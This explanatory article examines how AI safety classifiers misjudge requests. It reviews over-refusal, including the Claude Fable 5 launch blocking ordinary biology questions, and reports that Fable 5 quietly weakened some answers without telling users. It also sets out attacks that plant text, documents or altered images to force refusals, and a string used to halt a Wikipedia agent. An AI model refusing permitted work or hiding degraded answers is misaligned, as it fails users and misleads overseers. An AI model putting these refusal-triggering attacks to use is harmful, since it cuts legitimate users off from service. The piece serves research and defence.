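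Demirkiran and Ernstberger found even less sensitivity to wording. They reworded users' requests in six ways, all in English, and each general-purpose guard's average flip rate rose at most 1.4 percentage points above its ordinary inconsistency. Two guards built for agents rose by 1.8 and 3.5 points. But the guards were judging an agent's action, which never changed, and they could also read the record of what the agent had done so far. When the researchers removed the user's request, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. A guard that doesn't use the request won't be affected by its wording, so these small increases are weak evidence about guards whose main task is to judge the request itself.

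### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a guard flips on 10 of 200 pairs, or 5%. The true rate could be quite different, because another 200 pairs would probably give another number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p in n pairs, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the limits are about 2.7% and 9.0%. With 50 flips in 1,000 pairs they would be 3.8% and 6.5%. Even a guard with no flips in 200 pairs could have a true flip rate of nearly 2%.

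Flips can also show whether framing pushes verdicts in one direction. Random inconsistency should produce about as many flips one way as the other. Among 10 flips, chance would produce a split of 8 to 2 or more lopsided 11% of the time, so that split is weak evidence of a push. Chance would produce a split of 9 to 1 or more lopsided 2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues used this calculation, called the exact McNemar test. For Llama Guard 4 and the claimed educational purpose, the split was 34 to 1. They also corrected for trying nine passages on each judge, since enough comparisons will eventually produce a lopsided split by chance.

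Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but they often aren't. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 1,220 actions that came from only 58 user instructions. Translating one instruction into Turkish raised a guard's block rate on the 26 actions under it from 12% to 92%, so a single instruction produced about 20 flips. They acknowledge that this clustering probably makes their confidence intervals too narrow. Two hundred pairs built from 200 different requests give much more information than 200 rewrites of ten requests.

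Some studies use sets of rewrites instead of pairs and count a set as flipped if any rewrite in it changes the verdict. This makes the flip rate depend heavily on the size of the set. If each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip among ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If each rewrite flipped the verdict independently, a guard with a flip rate of 5% on pairs would have a rate of about 40% on sets of ten rewrites. Rewrites of one text usually flip together to some extent, so the actual rate for sets is usually lower. If the same 5% of texts flipped under every rewrite, it would stay at 5%. A flip rate for sets is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives their size.

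### Training guards to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured verdict flips in sets of paraphrases and trained guards to reduce them. They tested a smaller and a larger version of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A small language model paraphrased chatbot answers and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning. Each guard scored the remaining texts from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5.

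The table shows how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict, grouped by the guard's score for the original answer.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
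| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |

Ambiguous answers already score near the threshold, so it is unsurprising that a paraphrase can flip their verdicts. The more worrying result is that paraphrasing often turned a confident "unsafe" into "safe", while the reverse almost never happened. The flip rates for confident "unsafe" verdicts were round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that this group contained few answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

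To make a guard more consistent, the researchers chose one target score for each set and trained the guard to move every score toward it. If the n texts in a set have scores p₁ to pₙ and the target is t, the training minimizes the average distance

(1/n) × ( |p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t| ).

This training needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard's own scores. For the same reason, nothing in the training favors the right verdict, and a guard that gave every text the same score would meet the goal perfectly.

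The choice of training target therefore matters a great deal. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful answer get safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95. The guard correctly labels three of them unsafe, but the average is 0.54, so training toward the average would teach it to label all five safe. Pinneri and Louizos found that averaging gave some of the lowest flip rates but pushed scores so far upward that some guards no longer rated anything confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell. Using the median also lowered accuracy.

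Their solution, a "skew-aware" target, depends on how the scores are spread:

1. Convert each score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the differences near 0 and 1.
2. Find the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, which divide the ordered values into four equal parts, and compute the skewness, (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁). It is positive when a few values lie far above the rest and negative when a few lie far below.
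3. If the skewness is clearly positive, use the 25th percentile as the target. If it is clearly negative, use the 75th. Otherwise use the 40th, which leans slightly toward unsafe.

In the example, the skewness is about 0.85, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.30, and the guard learns to classify all five paraphrases as unsafe. The target follows the majority of each set, even when the majority is wrong. If most paraphrases of a harmful answer score as safe and a few score as unsafe, the target is high, and the guard learns to classify them all as safe.

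### How much the training helped

Pinneri and Louizos report that the training cut flip rates by about 58% on average. That figure can be misleading because it gives equal weight to the three confidence bands, and an answer can move between bands without any change of verdict. For example, they also tested temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by the same number. This makes a guard less confident but can't move any score across 0.5. In their results, it still lowered ShieldGemma's flip rate for ambiguous answers from about 50% to 3%, only because different answers now counted as ambiguous.

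A fairer comparison divides the original answers at the actual threshold. The table shows this comparison and each guard's accuracy on BeaverTails, a public set of answers that people have labeled safe or unsafe. Calibration error is the average gap between a guard's confidence and how often it is right. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

| Guard model | Flips from unsafe | Flips from safe | Accuracy | Calibration error |
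|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.28 → 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.26 → 0.18 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.42 |
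| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.44 |

After the training, the share of unsafe verdicts that flipped to safe fell for every guard, from 68% to 45% on average. The share of safe verdicts that flipped to unsafe rose for five of the six guards, from 1.6% to 2.6% on average. Going by these averages, the training would reduce the total number of flips only if more than about 4% of the answers were initially judged unsafe. It still looks worthwhile where the main concern is wrongly passing unsafe content.

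The other gains are modest. Pinneri and Louizos report an average relative improvement in accuracy of about 2.5%, or 1.6 percentage points. They also say calibration error fell by up to 40%, but the largest reduction in their detailed figures is closer to 35%. Calibration error rose for both Granite Guardian models, which were initially the best calibrated.

The researchers also tested four styles that the guards had not seen in training, including legalese and pirate talk, and concluded that the improvement carried over. Flips became less common for all six guards in the confidently unsafe band, but for only three in the confidently safe band. The largest drop in the safe band was for the smaller Granite Guardian, from 49.4% to 30.3%. Flips in that band rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite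 Guardian. The evidence for generalization is therefore stronger for wrongful passes than for wrongful blocks. Before training, ordinary paraphrases had flipped the verdict on fewer than 1% of confidently safe answers, so an unusual style changed verdicts much more often than a plain rewording did.

Some of the flips may have been correct, because the meaning check was weak. In a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs that the checking model called equivalent had been rated very similar by people. Stricter settings raised this to over 90% but rejected nearly all the genuine paraphrases. Probably fewer than 36% of the study's own pairs were bad, since a model had written the paraphrases to preserve the meaning. But in one published example, an order not to let anyone in became advice to prevent unauthorized access, and a guard model could reasonably score those differently.

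### Consistent and wrong

A guard can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma model had the lowest flip rate of the six guards, 6.5%, by the measure that averages the three bands. It had learned to give usually the same verdict on every version of an answer, but that verdict was often wrong, and its accuracy was 49.1%, about the same as a coin toss.

Flip rates therefore need to be reported alongside recall and the false positive rate, both of which require labeled texts. Most developers take these texts from public benchmarks, and a guard may have seen them or very similar ones in training. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guard models' accuracy on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful aim in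 a business or research setting. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Llama Guard 3 8B from 51.1% to 24.8%. A version of Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, which is within the 8.2-point margin of error for the new prompts.

Part of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything will do much better on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of all harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of all harmful ones. If those rates held on both sets, its accuracy would be about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, very close to what Young measured. The mix therefore accounts for almost all of its 26-point drop. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard predicts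 about 83% accuracy on the new prompts, so the mix doesn't explain most of its drop.

The cause of the real part is less clear. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts, but notes that the evidence can't prove this. The new prompts also differ in style from most of the public ones, and their author wrote them to be difficult. Some of their labels are debatable. For example, the paper illustrates its hard-to-detect attacks with a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guard could properly pass.

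Matched pairs could distinguish between these explanations. A tester could rewrite the public prompts in the style of the new ones and write new prompts in the blunt style of the public ones. If a guard did badly only on the rewritten public prompts, framing would be the likely cause. If it did badly on the new blunt prompts, it had probably learned the public collections too closely.

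## Harmless requests blocked because of their subject

Most wrongful blocks happen without an attacker, when someone asks an ordinary question about a disease, a piece of code or their own community and a classifier blocks it because the subject resembles a dangerous one. Researchers call this over-refusal, and since 2023 they have measured it with sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

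Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the first widely used test set, *XSTest*, by hand. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including questions that use words with two meanings (how to "kill" a computer process), questions about historical violence, and requests for private facts about fictional characters. Another 200 prompts use similar wording but are harmful, so a model can't do well by answering everything. With its standard instructions, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%.

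Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process for *OR-Bench*. One language model wrote harmful prompts, then rewrote them to keep the alarming subject but ask for nothing harmful. A panel of other models voted on whether each version was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several strong models had refused. Models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. The hard prompts were selected because models refused them, so refusal rates on that subset are weak evidence of how often ordinary users get refused.

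Both sets are now old enough that guard models may have trained on similar prompts, which may partly explain why far more of WildGuard's flags were correct on XSTest than on JailbreakBench. The POLY-GUARD benchmark, from 2025, is a harder test. Kang and colleagues had language models write examples that broke a specific safety rule, then rewrite them to keep the topic but comply with the rule. A guard that judges by topic will therefore treat both versions alike. The main results give recall and the combined score F1. If harmful and harmless examples are equally common, as the paper's balanced design implies, the false positive rate f follows from the recall r:

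f = 2r / F1 − 1 − r.

For WildGuard on cybersecurity, r is 0.862 and F1 is 0.802, so f is about 0.29. The table estimates f for several guards in the same way. These estimates are approximate and may be somewhat high, because the published scores may be averages over several kinds of risk.

| Guard model | Cybersecurity: recall | Cybersecurity: false positives | Law: recall | Law: false positives |
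|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86% | 29% | 64% | 3% |
| GPT-4o set up as a guard | 90% | 25% | 56% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90% | 22% | 74% | 11% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 80% | 19% | 33% | 11% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 90% | 12% | 50% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 6% | 66% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70% | 1% | 49% | 73% |

The guards that caught the most cybersecurity harm mostly blocked a lot of harmless cybersecurity content too, though MD-Judge 2 matched GPT-4o's recall with about half the false positives. The two Llama Guards rarely blocked cybersecurity content, but they apparently flagged harmless legal text at least as often as harmful legal text, probably because Meta's list of unsafe categories for these versions includes specialized legal and financial advice. The first Llama Guard had no such category, and its estimated false positive rate on law is only about 2%. The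 two guards may therefore be correctly applying rules that treat a whole subject as unsafe, even where this benchmark counts the result as an error.

### Code reviews and math problems

Filters also block prompts that wouldn't look dangerous to anyone. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three major cloud platforms, which it doesn't name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, finished the tests before March 10, 2025. It put the same language model behind every platform's filters and set the filters to their strictest level. The 1,000 harmless prompts covered code review, mathematics, general knowledge and images. The 123 harmful ones were jailbreaks that had worked in earlier tests. These are the results for the input filters:

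| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Code review | Math | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform 2 | 112 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform 3 | 114 | 131 | 25 | 95 | 11 |

Code review was the only kind of harmless prompt that all three platforms blocked, and it accounted for every wrongful block on Platforms 1 and 2. One filter blocked a Python script for plotting a model's data in 2D or 3D. Unit 42 suggests that keywords or formats common in code may resemble exploits. On Platform 3, however, nearly three-quarters of the blocked prompts were math problems, which have no obvious connection to any dangerous subject. Code and equations both look different from ordinary prose, so the filter may have reacted to format as well as subject. Unit 42 doesn't say how many prompts of each kind it used, so we can't tell what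 share of the code reviews each platform blocked.

With both platforms at their strictest settings, Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and these rates held, about 13% of Platform 2's flags would be correct, compared with 0.7% of Platform 3's. A filter can therefore block far fewer harmless prompts without missing many more attacks.

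### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that blocked much more than any it had used before. It offers the same model with fewer safeguards to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

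Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Many of the blocks that users then saw on harmless questions were therefore by design.

Complaints began almost immediately. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz as saying that the word "cancer" triggered the biology safeguard. Other users reported trouble with a security architect's résumé and with lab management software. Mike Famulare, who models the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation, reported that nearly every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, even if it was only "hello!". That message has no subject, so something else must have caused the switch, perhaps information that the software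 adds automatically. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" also triggered a fallback, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

These individual reports don't show how common the problem was. Neither does Anthropic's 5% figure, which combines correct and mistaken flags and averages over all users. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and almost all of them fell back, the average could still be below 5%, even though biologists would hardly ever get an answer from Fable 5.

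Outside tests suggest that refusal rates varied widely by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several organizations struggled to evaluate Fable 5. One of them, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The two scores on its overall index were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. This drop implies that the classifiers blocked at least about 38% of the questions, since a refusal lowers the score only if Opus 4.8 would have answered correctly.

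An unsigned report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested easier material. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
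| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's classifiers. The report stresses that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but the evidence for this is weak, because chance would produce a gap this large about 10% of the time if the true rates were equal. The evidence that the classifiers block most high-school biology questions is much stronger, since all 15 were blocked and the 95% interval for the true block rate starts at about 80%.

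The exam questions on computer security ask for facts, and the cybersecurity classifier may have responded mainly to practical tasks. This could explain why none of the questions were blocked, which seems to conflict with Vals AI's result.

Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI and not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who got a weakened answer by mistake would have been unable to recognize or report it. After strong criticism, Anthropic said within days that it would make these interventions visible.

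### The case for blocking too much

Anthropic's main argument is that the two errors have very different costs. Suppose a wrongful pass costs C, a wrongful block costs c, and a request has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it is better on average when

pC > (1 − p)c, or p > c / (C + c).

If passing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it makes sense to block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Nearly everything blocked at that threshold will be harmless.

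Anthropic has reasons to think C is large in biology. In its tests, Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex tasks and could have given significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmful work can also look like ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that refining the classifiers before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

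Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the decision on similar grounds, arguing that users' real alternative to falling back to Opus about 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This is a good answer to anyone who says the launch left them worse off, provided the fallback works, but it often didn't. Anthropic's API returned a refusal for a flagged request unless the developer had turned on the fallback. In the MMLU test, Claude Code returned an error, which could stop a larger automated job.

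A wrongful block may also do more harm than the argument implies. Anthropic itself considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to help the world, so blocking a drug researcher could prevent some of AI's most valuable uses. The argument also doesn't justify blocking every question on a subject. A high-school question about giraffes has essentially no chance of helping anyone build a weapon, so a classifier that scored it accurately would pass it even at a very low threshold. Fable 5's early classifiers apparently couldn't score such questions reliably.

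### Changes to the classifiers

The first major revision made the classifiers stricter. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users, then trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure for the increase. According to Anthropic, the bypass had only exposed routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, the extra wrongful blocks gave little direct protection, though access to the models depended on satisfying the government. Language models' own refusals also hinder cybersecurity defenders.

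On August 7, about two months after launch, Anthropic updated the biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company expected the largest improvement in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still fell back, now to the newer Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

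Anthropic gave no figure for how the change affected misses. It said only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends. The 85% reduction in fallbacks could have occurred with or without new misses. Suppose there had been 1,000 fallbacks before the change, 100 of them on content that the classifier was meant to stop. An 85% reduction would leave 150. These could be all 100 of the correct ones and 50 mistakes, or 60 correct ones and 90 mistakes, with 40 new misses.

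Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, the figure is weaker evidence of how a working biologist's requests would be handled.

Some users still found the filters too strict. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, quotes one who joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. The article also mentions reports that harmless requests had stopped sessions partway through a task while Anthropic was adjusting the classifiers.

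Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 and expected about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Under the old rules, the classifier was right to block a request to find a vulnerability, and under the new rules it was right to pass one. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1 and said the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

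People with a professional need can apply for access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity or the life sciences. This helps researchers whom Anthropic can vet, but a high-school student with a biology question still depends entirely on the classifier.

### Whose speech gets blocked

Biologists can tell that their subject is triggering the block. The cause may be harder to recognize in hate-speech moderation, where classifiers can react to how people speak or to the words they use for themselves. For instance, Dixon and colleagues' toxicity classifier gave a high toxicity score to a man's statement that he was gay.

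Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with dialect. In widely used collections of tweets, human annotators had disproportionately labeled African American English as offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in that dialect or came from users who identified as Black. In an experiment, annotators who were told a tweet's probable dialect were significantly less likely to label it offensive.

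This bias is harder to detect than a shortcut learned from accurate labels. If annotators wrongly label a friendly tweet as offensive and the classifier gives it the same label, a standard test counts the verdict as correct. The measured false positive rate can therefore look low for the group most affected by false positives. Matched pairs can still reveal the problem, because a tester can write the same harmless message in two dialects without relying on the old labels.

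*HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), avoids old labels in a similar way. It consists of 3,728 short texts written for 29 tests, 11 of which use harmless content that resembles hate. Some of the harmless texts contain slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, and others quote a hateful statement to condemn it. Perspective, a widely used moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged most texts of both kinds. Such moderation can remove replies from people who are being abused, and abusers can also trigger filters on purpose to silence their victims.

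Newer moderation systems built on language models still have these problems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, with five million queries. The services often treated identity terms such as "black" as signs of hate speech. They too often blocked counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, and harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

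Dialect also remains a problem. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three language models rate the toxicity of text in 60 language varieties. The ratings were less consistent across dialects of one language than across languages, and they agreed even less with human ratings. Inconsistent ratings can lead a classifier to block too much in one dialect or pass too much in another, so the study doesn't show that any particular group gets blocked more. To find that out, a developer would need the false positive rate for each dialect, based on labels from its speakers.

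## Triggering a filter to cut off other people

Anyone who can add text to another person's request may be able to get it wrongly blocked on purpose. Suppose the caseworkers at a housing charity use an AI system to draft letters from a shared template. Someone with access to the template adds a short phrase that the system's safety classifier treats as dangerous. Every request built on the template now contains the phrase, so the system refuses them all. Security researchers call this denial of service, which means making a service unavailable to its users. Many such attacks flood a server with traffic, but this one only requires the classifier to keep misjudging the phrase.

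### What the attack requires

The attacker needs to put text where the classifier will read it. Besides a shared template, this could be a web page, a customer review, a support ticket or a group chat.

The attack also works only if the classifier judges the whole input at once. If it judged the added phrase separately, the system could discard the phrase and answer the rest, which is one reason to isolate untrusted text. In a long conversation, the input usually includes earlier messages, so a single planted passage can keep causing refusals. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals will continue until the developer removes or rewords the message that caused them, or clears the conversation.

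The attack lasts longest when the victim can't see what caused the block or appeal it. A fixed refusal message doesn't give the cause, so people will probably look for the problem in their own words. Developers who monitor only errors can miss the refusal entirely, because Anthropic's API returns it as a successful response. The response now includes a category, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation. These narrow the search, but the example in Anthropic's guide doesn't identify the passage that triggered the refusal.

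### Short insertions that block most requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how many harmless requests an attacker could block. The requests included general questions, programming tasks and math problems. They considered attackers who could insert text into a user's requests, for example by tampering with a template file or tricking the user into using a bad template. They also considered attackers who could corrupt the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. A range in the table covers different versions of the same attack.

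| What the attacker can do | Target | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Insert text, with access to the target's weights | Llama Guard 3 | 81.8–98.9% |
| Insert text, without the weights | Llama Guard 3 | 51.3–86.6% |
| Insert text, without the weights | GPT-3.5 | 15.5–52.7% |
| Insert text, without the weights | GPT-4o | 12.0–15.5% |
| Corrupt the fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 | 57.4% |
| Corrupt the fine-tuning data | GPT-4o | 2.3% |
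| Corrupt the fine-tuning data and insert text | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% |
| Corrupt the fine-tuning data and insert text | GPT-4o | 12.5% |

An attacker who had Llama Guard 3's weights could make it block over 97% of requests by inserting about 30 characters of innocuous-looking text into them. Meta publishes the weights, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker has them if a service uses the guard unmodified. The attack worked less well on long requests and when the position of the inserted text varied.

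Later versions of Llama Guard were also easier to exploit. The share of requests blocked rose from 76% for the first version to 90% for the second and 93% for the third, averaged over the seven versions of the attack that used the weights. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers weren't paying attention to deliberately triggered false positives.

Insertions made for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes a model harder to mislead with meaningless text, but this explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense. GPT-4o was also refusing requests as part of its own answers, whereas Llama Guard only labels content, and that difference could matter as much as how capable the model is.

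The researchers tried two kinds of existing defense, randomly altering parts of the input and adding protective text. Both reduced the attack's success. But the protective text, and one version of the random alteration, also cut recall to below 30% and pushed the false positive rate above 10% on normal data, which would make the guard ineffective even without an attack. The researchers recommend protecting against software flaws and phishing, and checking the whole pipeline by hand if many requests start to fail.

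### Altered images and newer guards

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated these tests directly on current text guards. The closest follow-up uses images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) slightly altered ordinary photographs and submitted them to four guards that process images and text together. In their scenario, an attacker posts such a photo online, and a stranger downloads it and asks an AI service to edit or describe it. The attacker can't know what the stranger will ask, so the researchers tested each photo with ten realistic requests that they hadn't used when altering it.

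The guards blocked at most 0.4% of these requests with the original photos, but between 75.6% and 85.9% with the altered ones, depending on the guard and the set of photos. In separate tests on two of the guards, the researchers also tried to control which label the photos got, such as violent crime or sexual content, and succeeded with between 76.7% and 80.6% of the altered photos. Some services count flags against a user's account, so a victim could in principle face consequences beyond one blocked request, though the study didn't test this.

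The attack needed the guard's weights, and photos altered for one guard worked on another at most 3.7% of the time. A service that keeps its guard private is therefore much safer from this method. Simple image cleaning helped less. For photos with smaller alterations, compression lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the most effective smoothing lowered it to 61.4%.

A guard's false positive rate on ordinary content doesn't predict how it will respond to content designed to trigger it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) argues that developers should treat false positives on harmless text as a measure of the service's availability, not as a minor inconvenience. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that planted content can also reduce availability without causing a wrong verdict, by making a guard reason for so long that it delays the service.

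### Documents that stop a system from answering

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A travel site, for instance, might retrieve five reviews of a hotel and have a model summarize them. Since anyone can write a review, the hotel's owner could add one that makes the model refuse to summarize the rest.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tested this kind of attack on six small open models. For each question, they added one document to a collection of millions and checked whether the system still answered. Depending on the model and the setup, it stopped answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before, even though at least four of the five documents it retrieved were genuine. The system never retrieved the planted document for any of the other test questions, so someone who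 checked it with a different question would have noticed nothing wrong.

Many of these failures were claims of a lack of information rather than safety refusals, because the researchers counted any response that didn't answer the question. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied safety refusals more directly by planting text meant to trigger the model's own safeguards. With one planted text per question, eight models failed to answer between 24.6% and 97.1% of the targeted questions. GPT-4 failed on 79.3% in one collection but about 25% in each of the other two.

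All these models are now old, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. When Shafran and colleagues tried their documents on eight larger or commercial models, at most 13% of questions went unanswered in any test. Documents made specifically for GPT-4o blocked 1 of 10 questions, and those made for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked 3 of 10 each. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the results show that the attack could work on commercial models of the time.

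Shafran and colleagues also warn that a model can score well on safety and still have this weakness. Of the three models they compared on the DecodingTrust benchmark, the one with the best overall score, Llama 2 7B, was the easiest to block. A model trained to refuse whenever an answer might be harmful could well be easier to push into refusing. But three models are too few to establish a general pattern, and rankings on other safety benchmarks didn't match the models' resistance to the attack.

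Several defenses worked at least partly. The planted documents read like gibberish, so a filter for unnatural text could usually detect them, although an attacker might learn to write more natural ones. Rewording the user's question before the lookup reduced the attack's success rate to 16% or less. When there was no attack, rewording stopped the system from answering 5% to 14% of questions, but let it answer another 6% to 10% that it had previously failed to answer, depending on the model. Four of the six models lost more answers than they gained.

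Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text had mixed results. One such method, SecAlign, reduced the attack's success rate from 25–60% to 5–20%. Another, StruQ, increased it in eight of nine tests. Each test used only 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### A kill switch on Wikipedia

People have also used refusals against someone else's AI system outside the laboratory. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which ran on Claude, was writing Wikipedia articles against the site's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor silenced the agent with a string of characters that makes Claude stop. Another editor tried the same thing about a week later, but it had no effect, apparently because the agent's operator had changed the code. Gizmodo reported that the string didn't work, which fits only the second attempt.

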